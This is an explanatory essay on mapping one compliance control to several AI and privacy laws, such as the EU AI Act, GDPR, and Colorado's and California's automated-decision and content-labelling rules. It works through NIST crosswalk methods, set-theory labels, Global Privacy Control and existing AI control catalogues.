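# Can One Technical Control Satisfy Many AI Laws at Once?

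## What would it mean for one control to satisfy several AI laws?

A company that offers an AI system in several places usually has to obey a different law in each. The European Union has the AI Act, a general statute that takes effect in stages. China has rules requiring online services to label AI-generated content. California and Colorado have laws on automated decisions, and California has another on AI-generated images, audio and video. These laws overlap a good deal. Several call for a person to check automated decisions, or for a mark on AI-generated images, so engineers and lawyers want to build each safeguard once and use it everywhere. Security and privacy teams have worked this way for years. They describe a safeguard once and link it, in a table called a crosswalk, to every rule it helps to meet.

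Whether the habit carries over to AI laws depends on what counts as a single safeguard. Two imaginary products can serve as examples. The first is a tool for scoring job applicants, used by employers in Germany, Colorado and California. The second is an image generator offered by its maker in China, the EU and California.

### From a legal duty to a log file

For the scoring tool in Germany, one relevant law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects or affect them about as seriously. Exceptions include the applicant's consent and the needs of a contract, but an employer relying on either must still let the applicant contest the result and have a person step in. That duty is a requirement, meaning something a particular provision of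 a law obliges a particular party to do or achieve.

The employer responds with a control, which is a safeguard described by its purpose. Its policy manual might read "a trained person reviews adverse decisions". To carry out the control, the employer also needs a mechanism, which could be a screen where a recruiter sees the application, the score and the applicant's objection, and can click a button to reverse the rejection. The screen needs a configuration, meaning the settings and tasks that fit the control to this one requirement, such as which recruiters receive the cases, how quickly they must act and what the software records. The employer also keeps evidence, here a log of who reviewed which rejection and with what result, because an auditor or a regulator may want proof that the control operated.

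Whether the employer can now use "one control" in Germany, Colorado and California depends on whether the phrase refers to the sentence in the manual or to the screen. The sentence almost certainly works in all three, but that tells us little, because it is loose enough to fit nearly any rule on human review. The screen may well not work in all three. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, sets out California's test for "human involvement", which decides whether the state's rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) apply to a tool. While the employer is still deciding, the reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, weigh it alongside any other relevant information, and have the power to settle or change the outcome based on that analysis. The German screen opens only after a rejected applicant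 complains, so it does nothing to meet the Californian test, even though the manual has the same wording in both offices. The logs also differ, because the German ones have to show that somebody dealt with each complaint and the Californian ones that somebody weighed each score.

A written policy can therefore satisfy five laws even when no single practice that an inspector could observe satisfies all of them. A control also appears to satisfy more laws when its wording is vaguer.

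### A test for shared mechanisms

The question gets sharper at the level of mechanisms. For each law *r*, let S_r be the set of mechanisms that law *r* permits for a given task, such as telling viewers that a picture is machine-made. One mechanism suffices for laws 1 to *n* only if the sets have a common member:

S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ ≠ ∅

For this purpose a mechanism comes with its settings fixed. A review screen that behaves one way for Berlin and another way for Denver is one program, but it counts as two members, since otherwise anyone could put two unrelated programs behind a switch and pass the test. (Such software is often a sensible thing to build. It just isn't a case of one mechanism meeting both laws.)

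Every pair of laws can be compatible even when no single control satisfies all of them. Suppose one law lets a service put its label at the top or the bottom of an image, another at the bottom or the side, and a third at the side or the top, and each allows only one label. Any two of these laws share a position, but no position satisfies all three. A company that compared its markets only in pairs would miss the conflict.

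When a company runs the test on real laws, it can meet four kinds of case.

Requirements are nested when meeting the strictest one also meets the others. In terms of sets, the strictest law's S_r lies inside all the others. For example, California and Colorado both require a notice before an employer uses the scoring tool. Zweifel-Keegan describes Colorado's notice as more limited: it must state that the employer uses the technology and how to get more information, while California's must also explain, among other things, the right to opt out and how the tool works. A notice that meets California's standard should come close to meeting Colorado's.

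Requirements are additive when they differ but separate parts of one system can meet them side by side. China's labelling measures require both a visible label on an image and a hidden one in the file. California requires only a hidden disclosure, but specifies its contents in SB 1000, the September 2026 act that rewrote the state's AI Transparency Act. The text published by CalMatters (2026) lists the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The visible label and the hidden disclosure cannot replace each other, but a generator can write both into the same file. One control can therefore satisfy both laws, but it has two parts, and each further law may add another.

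A scope test decides whether a law applies to a system at all, and sometimes the choice of mechanism determines the result. In California, a recruiter who meets the three conditions for human involvement takes the scoring tool out of the ADMT rules. In Colorado, the same recruiter reading the same scores will usually leave the tool within the law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the official summary of the state's act, defines the technology broadly enough to include output that someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision. The act's duties begin when that output materially influences the decision, which, as Zweifel-Keegan explains, means that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

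In the notation above, S_r contains every mechanism that meets the law's duties and every mechanism that keeps the system outside the law's scope. Relying on the second kind is risky because if the recruiter starts approving whatever the score suggests, California's rules will apply and the employer will have sent none of the notices they require.

The European Union has a similar trap. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. High-risk systems are those in categories that carry the Act's heaviest duties, including hiring. A vendor that rebuilds its scoring tool in 2028 to satisfy Colorado could therefore bring the tool under the EU's rules, if the rebuild is significant enough.

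Requirements are contradictory when one demands what another forbids, so no single mechanism can meet both. SB 1000 requires makers of image generators to offer a free tool that checks whether a picture came from their system, and it bars them from keeping personal information about the tool's users beyond what is strictly necessary to comply. If a country required makers to record the identity of everyone who checked a picture, no tool could obey both laws for the same user. The maker could still run separate tools in the two places if it could tell which law applies to each user.

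Legislators can also create nested requirements by declaring that meeting one law counts as meeting another. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of products with digital elements. If a high-risk AI system meets that act's essential cybersecurity requirements, the EU treats it as also meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the maker's declaration of conformity covers them. The amending regulation also instructs the European Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it may limit AI Act duties because certain EU product-safety laws already give equal protection. Similarly, those who follow harmonised standards, a type of European technical standard, gain a presumption of conformity with the law. But all of these measures operate within EU law, and the Commission has no power to declare that a system that meets the AI Act also meets Colorado's AI law.

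### Duties that no mechanism discharges

The test does not apply to some duties, because they require a person or organisation to do something that a screen or watermark cannot do for them. For example, if a provider (the party that develops an AI system or puts it on the market) concludes that a system with one of the AI Act's listed uses poses no significant risk, it must still document that assessment and register the system in an EU database. Providers of high-risk systems that come under the Commission's AI Office must report serious incidents to that office.

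California has several such duties. According to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), an announcement by the state's privacy agency, businesses that must carry out risk assessments have until 1 April 2028 to send the agency an attestation that they did so and a summary. Under SB 1000, if the maker of an image generator knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the maker has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A notified licensee has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and to report back. If the licensee doesn't, the maker must report it to the state's Attorney General.

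Software can help with all of this, since a good log may be how a provider discovers the incident. But someone still has to send the report, and a report to the AI Office does not count as a report to California.

### Whom the laws bind, and from when

The test only matters where the laws apply to the same product at the same time, so their dates matter. Accounts differ on when the EU's amendment was adopted. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council made its decision on 29 June. The Official Journal dates the amendment 8 July. It was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The table shows the legal position in December 2026.

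| Law | Whom it binds | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act as amended by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744: marking of AI-generated content | Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text | Since 2 August 2026; since 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before 2 August |
| EU AI Act as amended: high-risk systems | Providers and deployers (the parties that use the systems) | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
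| GDPR Article 22 | Organisations that decide why and how to process personal data | Since 25 May 2018 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers of ADMT that materially influences consequential decisions, whatever their size | Decisions made from 1 January 2027 |
| California ADMT regulations | Businesses under the state's consumer privacy act that use ADMT for significant decisions | From 1 January 2027 |
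| California SB 942, the AI Transparency Act, as rewritten by SB 1000 | Anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California, with exceptions for video games and, until 2029, assistive technology | Since 2 August 2026; in its new form since 30 September 2026 |
| China's labelling measures | Online services that generate or distribute AI content, app stores, and users who post it | Since 1 September 2025 |

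In December 2026, the image generator already falls under the labelling rules of all three of its markets, while the scoring tool falls only under the GDPR. Colorado's and California's rules on automated decisions start to apply to the scoring tool on 1 January 2027, and the EU's high-risk rules eleven months later.

The middle column matters as much as the dates because the laws cover different organizations. California's ADMT duties apply only to businesses that use the tool and are covered by the state's privacy act. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business is covered if it meets any of three thresholds: roughly $28 million in annual revenue, personal information on 100,000 consumers or households a year, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado has no size threshold and covers nonprofits, so a charity with ten employees could owe its applicants a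 notice in Denver but not in Los Angeles. Colorado also requires the developer to supply information to the employers that use its tool. Human review involves both companies, since the vendor builds the screen and the employer supplies the recruiter, so neither can show on its own that the control works.

Several of these entries may change. California's act is the clearest example. It became operative on 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) carries a statement in which the chairs of the group behind the EU's code of practice on marking AI content called the European rules "aligned" with the act. Eight weeks later SB 1000 was law. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), it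 dropped the duty to offer users a visible label, removed the threshold of one million monthly users, and required the hidden disclosure to indicate whether the system created or altered the content. From 30 September, a hidden disclosure that had satisfied the act the day before could violate it if it lacked that indication.

Colorado's position is even less settled. The governor signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI could delay it. The state's Department of Law published interim draft rules on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that the final rules would appear only shortly before 1 January, and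 asked for a grace period of at least twelve months after their publication. The October draft kept the January date, with an assurance that the Attorney General would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw points out that this assurance does not bind anyone's later decisions. The detailed rules could therefore still change after an employer designs its review screen in December 2026.

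## How do security and privacy teams map one control to many rules?

An employer that plans to use a scoring tool in Denver on 1 January cannot wait for Colorado's final rules before it starts work. It has to compare the existing texts and record which safeguard addresses which provision, in a form that it can correct when a text changes. Some security and privacy teams start from an internal list of controls and map it to both industry standards and laws. The OSCAL Foundation (2025), which works on a machine-readable format for controls, described this approach in a presentation on mapping.

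The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published detailed instructions for drawing such links. In *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) complain that many existing tables link two items without recording how they relate. For example, a table might link a standard's identity governance control to AC-2, the account management entry in NIST's catalogue of security controls, without showing whether the two are equivalent, one is a component of the other, or they merely overlap. The reader still has to compare both documents to find out.

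### From a bare link to a labelled one

The remedy begins with a use case, which the mapper writes down before comparing anything. It states who will use the table and why, what kinds of item the table links, in which direction, and how complete it will be. For the scoring tool, a use case could be "the vendor's lawyers need to know which items in California's notice a Colorado notice leaves out". That sentence limits the table to the contents of notices, sets its direction from California to Colorado, and requires it to cover every Californian item. An engineer who wants to know which software features help deliver a notice would need a different table, even though it would cite the same two laws.

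Scarfone and colleagues advise against recording every link, because a table full of weak ones loses its value. They recommend keeping the strongest direct links. They also warn about the level of detail, since a document with 10 broad headings may have 1,000 specific items under them.

The mapper then picks a relationship style, a fixed vocabulary for describing links. NIST's simplest style, the concept crosswalk, records only that two items are related. It suits a first draft or a pointer to further reading.

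The supportive style records how one item helps to achieve another. The mapper writes that A supports B and can add a property to show whether A is one example of how to achieve B, an integral part of B, or something that must come before B. In a NIST project on connecting devices to networks, the mappers recorded a service that signs digital certificates as one example of how to manage credentials, since an organisation could manage them by other means. They recorded the same service as integral to tying a credential to a verified identity. The style also has labels for items that are identical, equivalent or "contrary", NIST's term for items that contradict each other.

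The set theory style treats each item as a set of contents. The mapper labels item A as a subset of B, a superset of B, equal to B, intersecting with B, or unrelated to B. This style works best when two documents are closely related, such as two editions of one standard. It has no label for contradiction, which matters when mapping laws. Two provisions with opposite requirements on the same topic would have to go under "intersects with", alongside pairs that a company can easily satisfy together.

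Finally, the mapper goes through the pairs one by one and writes down the reason for each label. Scarfone and colleagues suggest starting with a sample and having other experts review it, to catch one person's bias before it affects the whole table.

### The same pair under different rationales

In the set theory style, every label needs a rationale that states how the mapper compared the two items. The rationale is syntactic if the mapper compared their wording, semantic if the mapper compared their meaning, and functional if the mapper compared the results of carrying them out.

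NIST gives the example of entry PR.AC-1 in its cybersecurity framework and entry PR.AC-P1 in its privacy framework. Both call on an organisation to issue, manage, verify, revoke and audit identities and credentials. The cybersecurity entry covers "authorized devices, users and processes", and the privacy entry covers "authorized individuals, processes, and devices". Compared word for word, the entries intersect, because each contains a word the other lacks. They are equal in meaning if "users" and "individuals" mean the same thing in their respective documents. If users are only some of the individuals, the cybersecurity entry is a subset of the privacy entry. NIST's published mapping lists the two as semantically equal.

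A functional comparison would require checking what an organisation does under each entry. If it audits its employees' accounts under the cybersecurity entry, and its customers' accounts as well under the privacy entry, the results differ even if the entries are worded similarly. The same problem arises in AI law, where California and Colorado both regulate "automated decision-making technology". A syntactic comparison would treat the terms as equal, but a recruiter's review can take a tool out of California's rules and leave it within Colorado's.

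The rationale can reverse the direction of a label. NIST's *OSCAL Control Layer*, the documentation for its machine-readable format, compares the control "Implement TLS" with "Implement TLS version 1.2 or above". (TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections.) Under the syntactic rationale, plain TLS is a subset because it requires less. Under the functional rationale, it is a superset because four versions of TLS satisfy it and only two satisfy the stricter control. Both labels are defensible, depending on whether the mapping compares what the controls require or the ways to satisfy them.

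Scarfone and colleagues seem to count demands even under the functional rationale. They list PR.AC-2, "Physical access to assets is managed and protected", as a functional superset of a privacy entry that covers only managing physical access to data and devices. The more demanding entry is the superset here but the subset in the TLS example, so software that merged tables built on both conventions would produce errors without warning. Scarfone and colleagues also give a rule for converting set labels into supportive ones. Under this rule, a superset is "supported by" its counterpart as an integral part, meaning that nobody can achieve the superset without the counterpart. Applied to the functional TLS row, the rule wrongly implies that nobody can implement TLS without version 1.2 or above, when versions 1.0 and 1.1 would do.

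### What each label proves

For a company that wants to know whether it has complied, counting demands is the more useful convention. Let R be the set of things that a requirement demands, and C the set of things that a control achieves when people carry it out in full. (The sets S_r in the test for shared mechanisms count permitted mechanisms, so there the stricter law has the smaller set. With R, the stricter law usually has the larger one.)

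| Label of the requirement against the control | In sets | What doing the whole control achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to | R = C | Meets the requirement |
| Subset of | R ⊂ C | Meets the requirement, with something to spare |
| Superset of | R ⊃ C | Meets part of it and leaves R \ C to do |
| Intersects with | R and C share some members, and each has others | Meets R ∩ C and leaves R \ C to do |
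| No relationship | R ∩ C = ∅ | Meets none of it |

A bare link does not show the remainder R \ C. For example, an appendix to the fourth revision of NIST's control catalogue, reposted as *International Information Security Standards*, links NIST's entry PM-10 to control A.6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. The ISO control calls for an organisation to define and allocate all security responsibilities. Only one of PM-10's three parts is about assigning people to roles, so an organisation that implemented the ISO control and relied on the link would leave the other two undone. NIST therefore marks the link with an asterisk to show that the match is partial.

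"Intersects with" is the weakest label that still indicates overlap between two items. The part they don't share could be a minor formality or most of the work, so NIST's conversion rule requires an expert to review the pair again before anyone can call the relationship support. NIST's newer crosswalks need similar caution. According to NIST's *Out for Comment* (2024), a link in the 2024 draft between NIST's control catalogue and its cybersecurity framework means that the controls meet "at least part" of the outcome. Even a subset label proves compliance only if the control operates as described.

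### Links through a central list do not chain

A company needs 21 tables to compare every pair of seven laws, but only seven if it links each law to one central list. The difference grows quickly with the number of laws, which explains why central lists are so common. ServiceNow, Archer and MetricStream, three suppliers of risk-management software, all maintain such lists and link them to ISO 27001, the GDPR and several other documents, according to *The Amplifier Effect* (2026), a paper on software for compliance self-assessment.

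Two laws can each overlap the same central entry in the list without overlapping each other, so reading across from one law to the entry and then to the other law is unreliable. Suppose law A requires {1, 2}, the central entry contains {2, 3} and law B requires {3, 4}. Law A shares 2 with the entry, and the entry shares 3 with law B, but A and B have no member in common.

Suppose 1 is a right for applicants to contest a rejection, 2 is a person with the power to reverse it, 3 is training for reviewers, and 4 is yearly publication of statistics. The central entry, "human review", consists of the power to reverse and the training. The catalogue would list both laws beside "human review", but a company that did only what law A requires would meet none of law B's requirements.

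Some chains do hold, and the set labels show which.

| Law A to the central entry | Central entry to law B | What follows for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to | Equal to | A equals B |
| Subset of | Subset of | A is a subset of B |
| Superset of | Intersects with | A and B share something |
| Subset of | Superset of | Nothing |
| Intersects with | Intersects with | Nothing |

The fourth row describes the goal of a good catalogue, which is a central entry broad enough to contain both laws. Suppose law A requires {1}, law B requires {2} and the entry contains {1, 2}. A company that carries out the whole entry meets both laws, but a company that has shown only that it obeys law A has shown nothing about requirement 2, which is half of the entry and all of law B. A central list can support an inference from its own controls to each law, provided the company does everything in the entry. It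 cannot support an inference from one law to another unless every link between them is of the right kind.

NIST's guidance on its own catalogue makes the same point. The National Online Informative References (OLIR) programme collects mappings between NIST publications and other documents, and its website can derive new links between documents that map to the same NIST document. *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Keller, Quinn and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which requirement 3.4.1 in a NIST publication for government contractors links to control CM-8, which links to four outcomes in the cybersecurity framework. An analyst can then concentrate on those four outcomes instead of reading the whole framework. But Keller and colleagues describe the derived links as unverified starting points, and they warn that implementing one element does not imply compliance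 with the other, even where the relationship is "equal". NIST validates the claims in direct mappings of its own documents, but when an outside party maps a document that NIST doesn't own, NIST checks the format and source without validating the claims.

Chains of near-equal links are more reliable in practice than logic guarantees. In *Lost in Translation?*, Tordai, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2010) built two-step chains between vocabularies for medicine, museum collections and library subjects. Experts who judged samples accepted 74% to 92% of them as exact or close matches, depending on the vocabularies. Chains between a German and an American list of library headings did better (89%) than the direct links between the same lists (54%). A one-in-ten failure rate is tolerable in a library search but would be hard to accept in a compliance table. These chains also started from near-equality,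 a much stronger relationship than overlap. SKOS, a web standard for linking vocabularies, does not allow close matches to be chained, in order to avoid "compound errors", according to the definition on Statens vegvesen's *skos:closeMatch* page.

Checking every pair does not solve the problem either. In *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub*, Rovai (2026) linked a British government data standard to other vocabularies, including three for buildings, and used reasoning software to check that each merged pair was free of contradictions and added no new meaning to either side. After human review and an automatic check on the strength of each link, eleven of the twelve overlapping pairs passed. But when Rovai merged the links to the three building vocabularies, five categories in one vocabulary became logically impossible because two of the vocabularies used the word "floor" for different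 things. As with the three imaginary laws on label positions, the conflict appeared only when all three were combined. Removing one link repaired the merged set.

### Do two mappers draw the same links?

A mapping also depends on who made it. Researchers usually measure agreement between people with a statistic such as kappa or alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when they agree no more often than chance.

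The closest measurement to legal mapping comes from medicine regulation. In *RegDivergence-101* (2026), two people independently judged whether 101 pairs of life-science rules from different jurisdictions agreed, diverged, or included one that did not address the point. They gave the same answer for about 90% of the pairs (kappa 0.85). They rarely disagreed about whether a rule addressed the point, and more often about whether two rules agreed or diverged. Four of their ten disagreements remained borderline after discussion. Neither had formal credentials in regulatory affairs, both worked on AI products for the industry, and their instructions were framed differently, so the figure shows how consistent two informed readers were, but not whether either was right.

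*Your ATs to Ts* (Hamer, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) linked a public list of attack techniques to 73 tasks that protect software supply chains. The team used four methods: following chains of existing mappings, querying a language model, comparing the tasks with the attack list's own mitigations, and reading 106 reports of real attacks. The methods produced 4,458 different links, but agreement between them was barely better than chance (alpha = 0.1). The team kept the 251 links that at least three methods had found. Two researchers later judged a shortlist of 437 further candidates independently and disagreed on 26 (kappa = 0.85).

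The gap probably has two causes. The four methods drew on different evidence, while the two researchers read the same descriptions. The researchers also judged a shortlist instead of searching thousands of possible pairs. A compliance team linking two laws from scratch is in a position closer to that of the four methods.

People can disagree about which legal statements contain requirements before the mapping, and about whether a system complies after it. In *Mining and Classifying Privacy and Data Protection Requirements in Issue Reports* (2021), three researchers decided which of 149 statements drawn from the GDPR contained a privacy requirement. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80, and they needed a meeting to settle 20 statements. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), groups of three legal experts judged whether excerpts of technical documentation complied with the EU AI Act. Their agreement,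 measured by alpha, was 0.65, which the benchmark's researchers considered too low for strong conclusions.

Many mappings are never tested this way. In *AppSec Core* (2026), a model for secure software development, a single curator produced and reviewed the mappings, and nobody has measured agreement between raters. *AspisAI* (2026), a compliance-monitoring framework, compares seven of its mappings with NIST's official ones. Four matched exactly, and the other three pointed to neighbouring controls in the same ISO family. The sample is small, but it shows how a mapper can choose the right family and still cite a different control. None of these studies had people apply NIST's set labels to two laws, which takes finer judgement than choosing "agree" or "diverge", so agreement on that task could well be lower than 0.85.

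### One file of evidence for two audits

Despite these difficulties, mapping saves a lot of work at audit time. Companies that sell software to other businesses often need both a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate. SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a service company's controls, measured against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. ISO 27001 certification covers the system an organisation uses to manage its information security.

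Suppose such a company has a control that requires managers to review staff access every quarter. The company exports a list of accounts, the managers mark the ones to remove, and the IT department closes them. The evidence consists of the list, the managers' decisions and the removal records. The 2013 edition of ISO 27001 had a control for this review, A.9.2.5, and the access criteria in SOC 2 also cover it. The company can file the evidence once and give it to both auditors.

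The company reuses the same evidence for both audits, but each auditor decides separately what it proves. For a SOC 2 report that covers operation over time, the accountant tests a sample from the period under review, so a file from outside that period is useless. The ISO auditor will want to see the risk assessment that led to the control, as well as the internal audits and management reviews that the standard requires. The file must also cover the systems in scope for each audit.

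Evidence collected for a strict requirement is easier to reuse for a loose one than the reverse. In the TLS example, a scan showing that a server accepts only versions 1.2 and 1.3 would satisfy an auditor of either control. If the scan showed only that the server uses TLS, it would satisfy the looser control, but the auditor of the stricter one would need more tests. NIST's control mapping format lets software reuse one document's assessment results and evidence for another, which is safe only if the mapping is accurate.

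Automatic copying also spreads mistakes. Compliance tools such as Drata and Vanta offer mappings designed around SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and the open code of another tool, CyberBridge, copies answers and evidence files between linked questions. If a manager wrongly reports that all staff have had their training, the same wrong answer can appear under every linked framework. *The Amplifier Effect* locates this risk in controls that software cannot observe directly. Automated monitoring works well for accounts, devices and cloud settings but poorly for training, awareness and governance. Software can monitor human review of AI decisions only in part. A log can record that a recruiter opened a file, but it can hardly show that the recruiter weighed the score against the rest of the application.

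How much work a company can reuse depends on how far two documents overlap, but an overlap percentage means little unless the mappers publish their rule for counting a match. NIST published its rule for mapping its own catalogue to ISO 27001. Its older tables linked controls that shared a topic, but for the 2013 edition of the ISO standard, the mappers considered whether implementing one control would satisfy the intent of the other. By that rule, ISO controls fully satisfied 111 of the 240 active controls in NIST's fourth revision, partly satisfied 25, and did not match the other 104. An organisation with every ISO control in place would therefore have fully covered a little under half of NIST's list.

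Counting in the opposite direction would give a different percentage because the ISO list is much shorter. Both documents have since changed. On the page for the current revision, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), NIST still warns readers not to assume equivalence from its tables, because the analysis can be subjective.

### One browser signal for many privacy laws

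Global Privacy Control, a browser setting or extension, shows how one mechanism can serve many laws when they are compatible with it. When a person turns it on, the browser attaches a short signal to its requests to websites, indicating that the person does not want their data sold or shared for targeted advertising. The person no longer has to find an opt-out form on every site. According to Mondaq's *California, Colorado and Connecticut Announce Coordinated Investigative Sweep to Enforce Compliance*, well over half of the US state privacy laws in force or forthcoming require businesses to honour such signals.

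The website has to detect the signal, work out which of its data flows the relevant state law covers, and stop them for that visitor. The configuration can vary because the laws use different terms. Foster Garvey's *Global Privacy Controls* describes California's duty as covering the sale and "sharing" of personal information, and state laws in general as concerned with sale, sharing and targeted advertising. A site that stops all three whenever it receives the signal also meets the narrower requirements on this point, so it does not need to work out which state's wording applies.

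The signal works across so many states because their laws all let a business go ahead until the person objects, and all treat the browser's message as an objection. Legislators and regulators had already aligned the rules, so engineers only had to make their systems read the signal. Jenner & Block's *State Consumer Privacy Enforcement Update* (2025) notes, however, that some companies stated in their privacy policies that they did not recognise it. In September 2025, California's privacy agency and the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint investigation into whether businesses were honouring the signal, as Freshfields' *OOPS! States Crack Down on Opt-Out Preference Signal Compliance* reports. From 1 January 2027, another California law, AB 566, will require browsers to build in an opt-out signal.

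In the European Union, by contrast, the ePrivacy Directive generally requires a website to get consent before it stores or reads information on a visitor's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the visitor has requested. The GDPR defines consent as a clear affirmative act, and in 2019 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in Planet49 that a pre-ticked box does not count.

When a visitor's browser sends no Global Privacy Control signal, an advertiser in Colorado may generally treat that as permission until the person objects. In Germany, the advertiser may not place its tracking cookie without consent, and a missing signal doesn't count as consent. Because the signal can only communicate a refusal, a site with European visitors needs a separate mechanism for consent, usually a banner with a real choice.

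A company could use the European default everywhere and track only people who click "accept". That would settle how to treat visitors in Europe and America who click nothing, but the company would lose advertising income from those Americans. The site would still need to detect browsers' opt-out signals and have a rule for Californians who click "accept" while their browser is sending one.

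## How far do the existing AI crosswalks reach?

Global Privacy Control needed little mapping because the state laws already treated the browser's signal in much the same way. AI laws have few signals like that, so a company that wants to reuse its safeguards has to work from a list of controls already linked to the laws. Researchers at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, published such a list in 2025. The Secure Controls Framework, a free catalogue of security and privacy controls, links controls to the EU AI Act, down to single paragraphs.

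### From over 100 draft controls to 42

*The Unified Control Framework* (Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman, 2025) is meant to stop companies from keeping separate checklists for risks and laws. It has a catalogue of risks, a library that restates legal provisions in simpler language, and a list of controls linked to both. A company picks the risks and laws that concern it and follows the links to the controls it needs.

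They started by distilling 50 risk scenarios of 15 types, such as toxic content or dependence on a single vendor, from three existing collections (the MIT AI Risk Repository, IBM's AI Risk Atlas and a risk framework from NIST). Their table of types adds up to 51. They used Anthropic's language model Claude to help group similar descriptions, and experts reviewed the groups. They then wrote at least one control for every scenario, more than 100 drafts in all. Many of these repeated each other, because documentation, testing and monitoring help against several risks. They merged the duplicates into 41 controls and added one more after a later test against a law.

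The 41 controls address an average of 4.1 risk scenarios each, with a range of one to eight. Control 22, for example, addresses eight by setting up a programme in which testers attack the company's own system to find its faults. These are counts of risks, however, and a control that helps with eight risks may still help with only one law. Eisenberg and colleagues also assume that a linked control reduces a risk by more than a negligible amount, but they don't estimate by how much.

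The total of 42 also depends on how broadly each control is defined. The paper acknowledges that a single control sometimes covers a large undertaking, such as developing a comprehensive security framework. Merging more controls could have cut the list to 20 without reducing the work required.

### What the match with Colorado's law measured

Eisenberg and colleagues tested their approach on a real law, the Colorado AI Act of 2024 (SB 24-205), which placed duties on developers and deployers of high-risk systems. They rewrote the act as a set of requirements and found controls that would meet 13 of the 14. Elsewhere in the paper they count only 12 requirements, eight for deployers and four for developers, and they don't explain the difference. The score hardly changes, since one miss in 12 gives 92% and one in 14 gives 93%, but the discrepancy shows that a single team can divide one law in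 two ways.

The result deserves some credit because the controls matched most of the requirements in Colorado's act, even though the team had based them on a list of risks and hadn't written them to fit the act.

The one that didn't was a duty on deployers to disclose that a high-risk system had caused algorithmic discrimination. The list had controls for privacy breaches and for content that broke company policy, but none for incidents in general, so the team added control 42, "Establish a general purpose incident response mechanism". The requirement now has a control beside it in the table, but a company can have a good process for handling incidents and still fail to make the required disclosure.

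Broad controls also match easily, as the employer's one-line control on human review did in Germany, Colorado and California.

### Each law sets its own configuration

Eisenberg and colleagues concede this point. They describe their controls as "relatively abstract" and say that each one must be configured for the particular use and law. As an example, they link New York City's Local Law 144, which requires audits of automated hiring tools, to the control "Establish and apply fairness testing and validation framework", but note that the law is more prescriptive and requires some form of disparate-impact calculation.

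Disparate impact compares how often a tool favours people from different groups. If the scoring tool passes 40 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the women's rate is 0.6 of the men's. The employer could instead test whether the scores predict job performance equally well for men and women. That is a reasonable fairness test and carries out the control, but it does not include the calculation New York requires.

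So the employer's compliance depends on the configuration, and Eisenberg and colleagues say a system for working out the right one is beyond the scope of their paper. They instead supply default actions for each control. For access to AI systems, they recommend that a company write an access policy, assign permissions by role, set up authentication, log access and review it regularly, and keep evidence such as configuration files and audit logs. The team used Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4o to draft this guidance and then merged the drafts. One to three members of a seven-person panel reviewed the guidance for each control.

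Another limit the paper lists is that its framework gives only one route to compliance for each requirement, although several may be valid. In the notation used earlier, the framework offers one member of S_r for each law, and two laws may well share another mechanism that it doesn't list.

No independent party has assessed whether a company that follows the framework complies with the law. Eisenberg and colleagues say that using it does not guarantee compliance. They tested their ideas mostly on colleagues and did not systematically survey practitioners at other companies. All three worked for Credo AI, and their paper recommends software that automates configuration and evidence collection. They therefore had a commercial interest in a good score when they rated the framework's match with Colorado's law.

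### The Secure Controls Framework and the AI Act

The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* (2026) is a much more detailed table that goes through the Act paragraph by paragraph. Each row pairs a paragraph with a control, uses one of NIST's set theory labels to describe how the paragraph relates to the control, and gives the pair a strength score of up to 10.

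The table below shows the number of rows for four articles. Article 9 covers risk management, Article 13 the information that providers give to deployers, Article 14 human oversight, and Article 50 what people must be told about AI systems and their output.

| AI Act article | Intersects with | Subset of | Equal to | No relationship | All rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 31 |
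| 13 | 14 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 20 |
| 14 | 15 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 24 |
| 50 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 54 | 15 | 4 | 10 | 83 |

About two thirds of the rows are labelled "intersects with", which means that an unknown part of the legal paragraph is still unmet. The ten rows marked "no relationship" are headings, introductory phrases and provisions that require no safeguard, such as the one directing the EU's AI Office to encourage codes of practice, so they aren't gaps in the catalogue.

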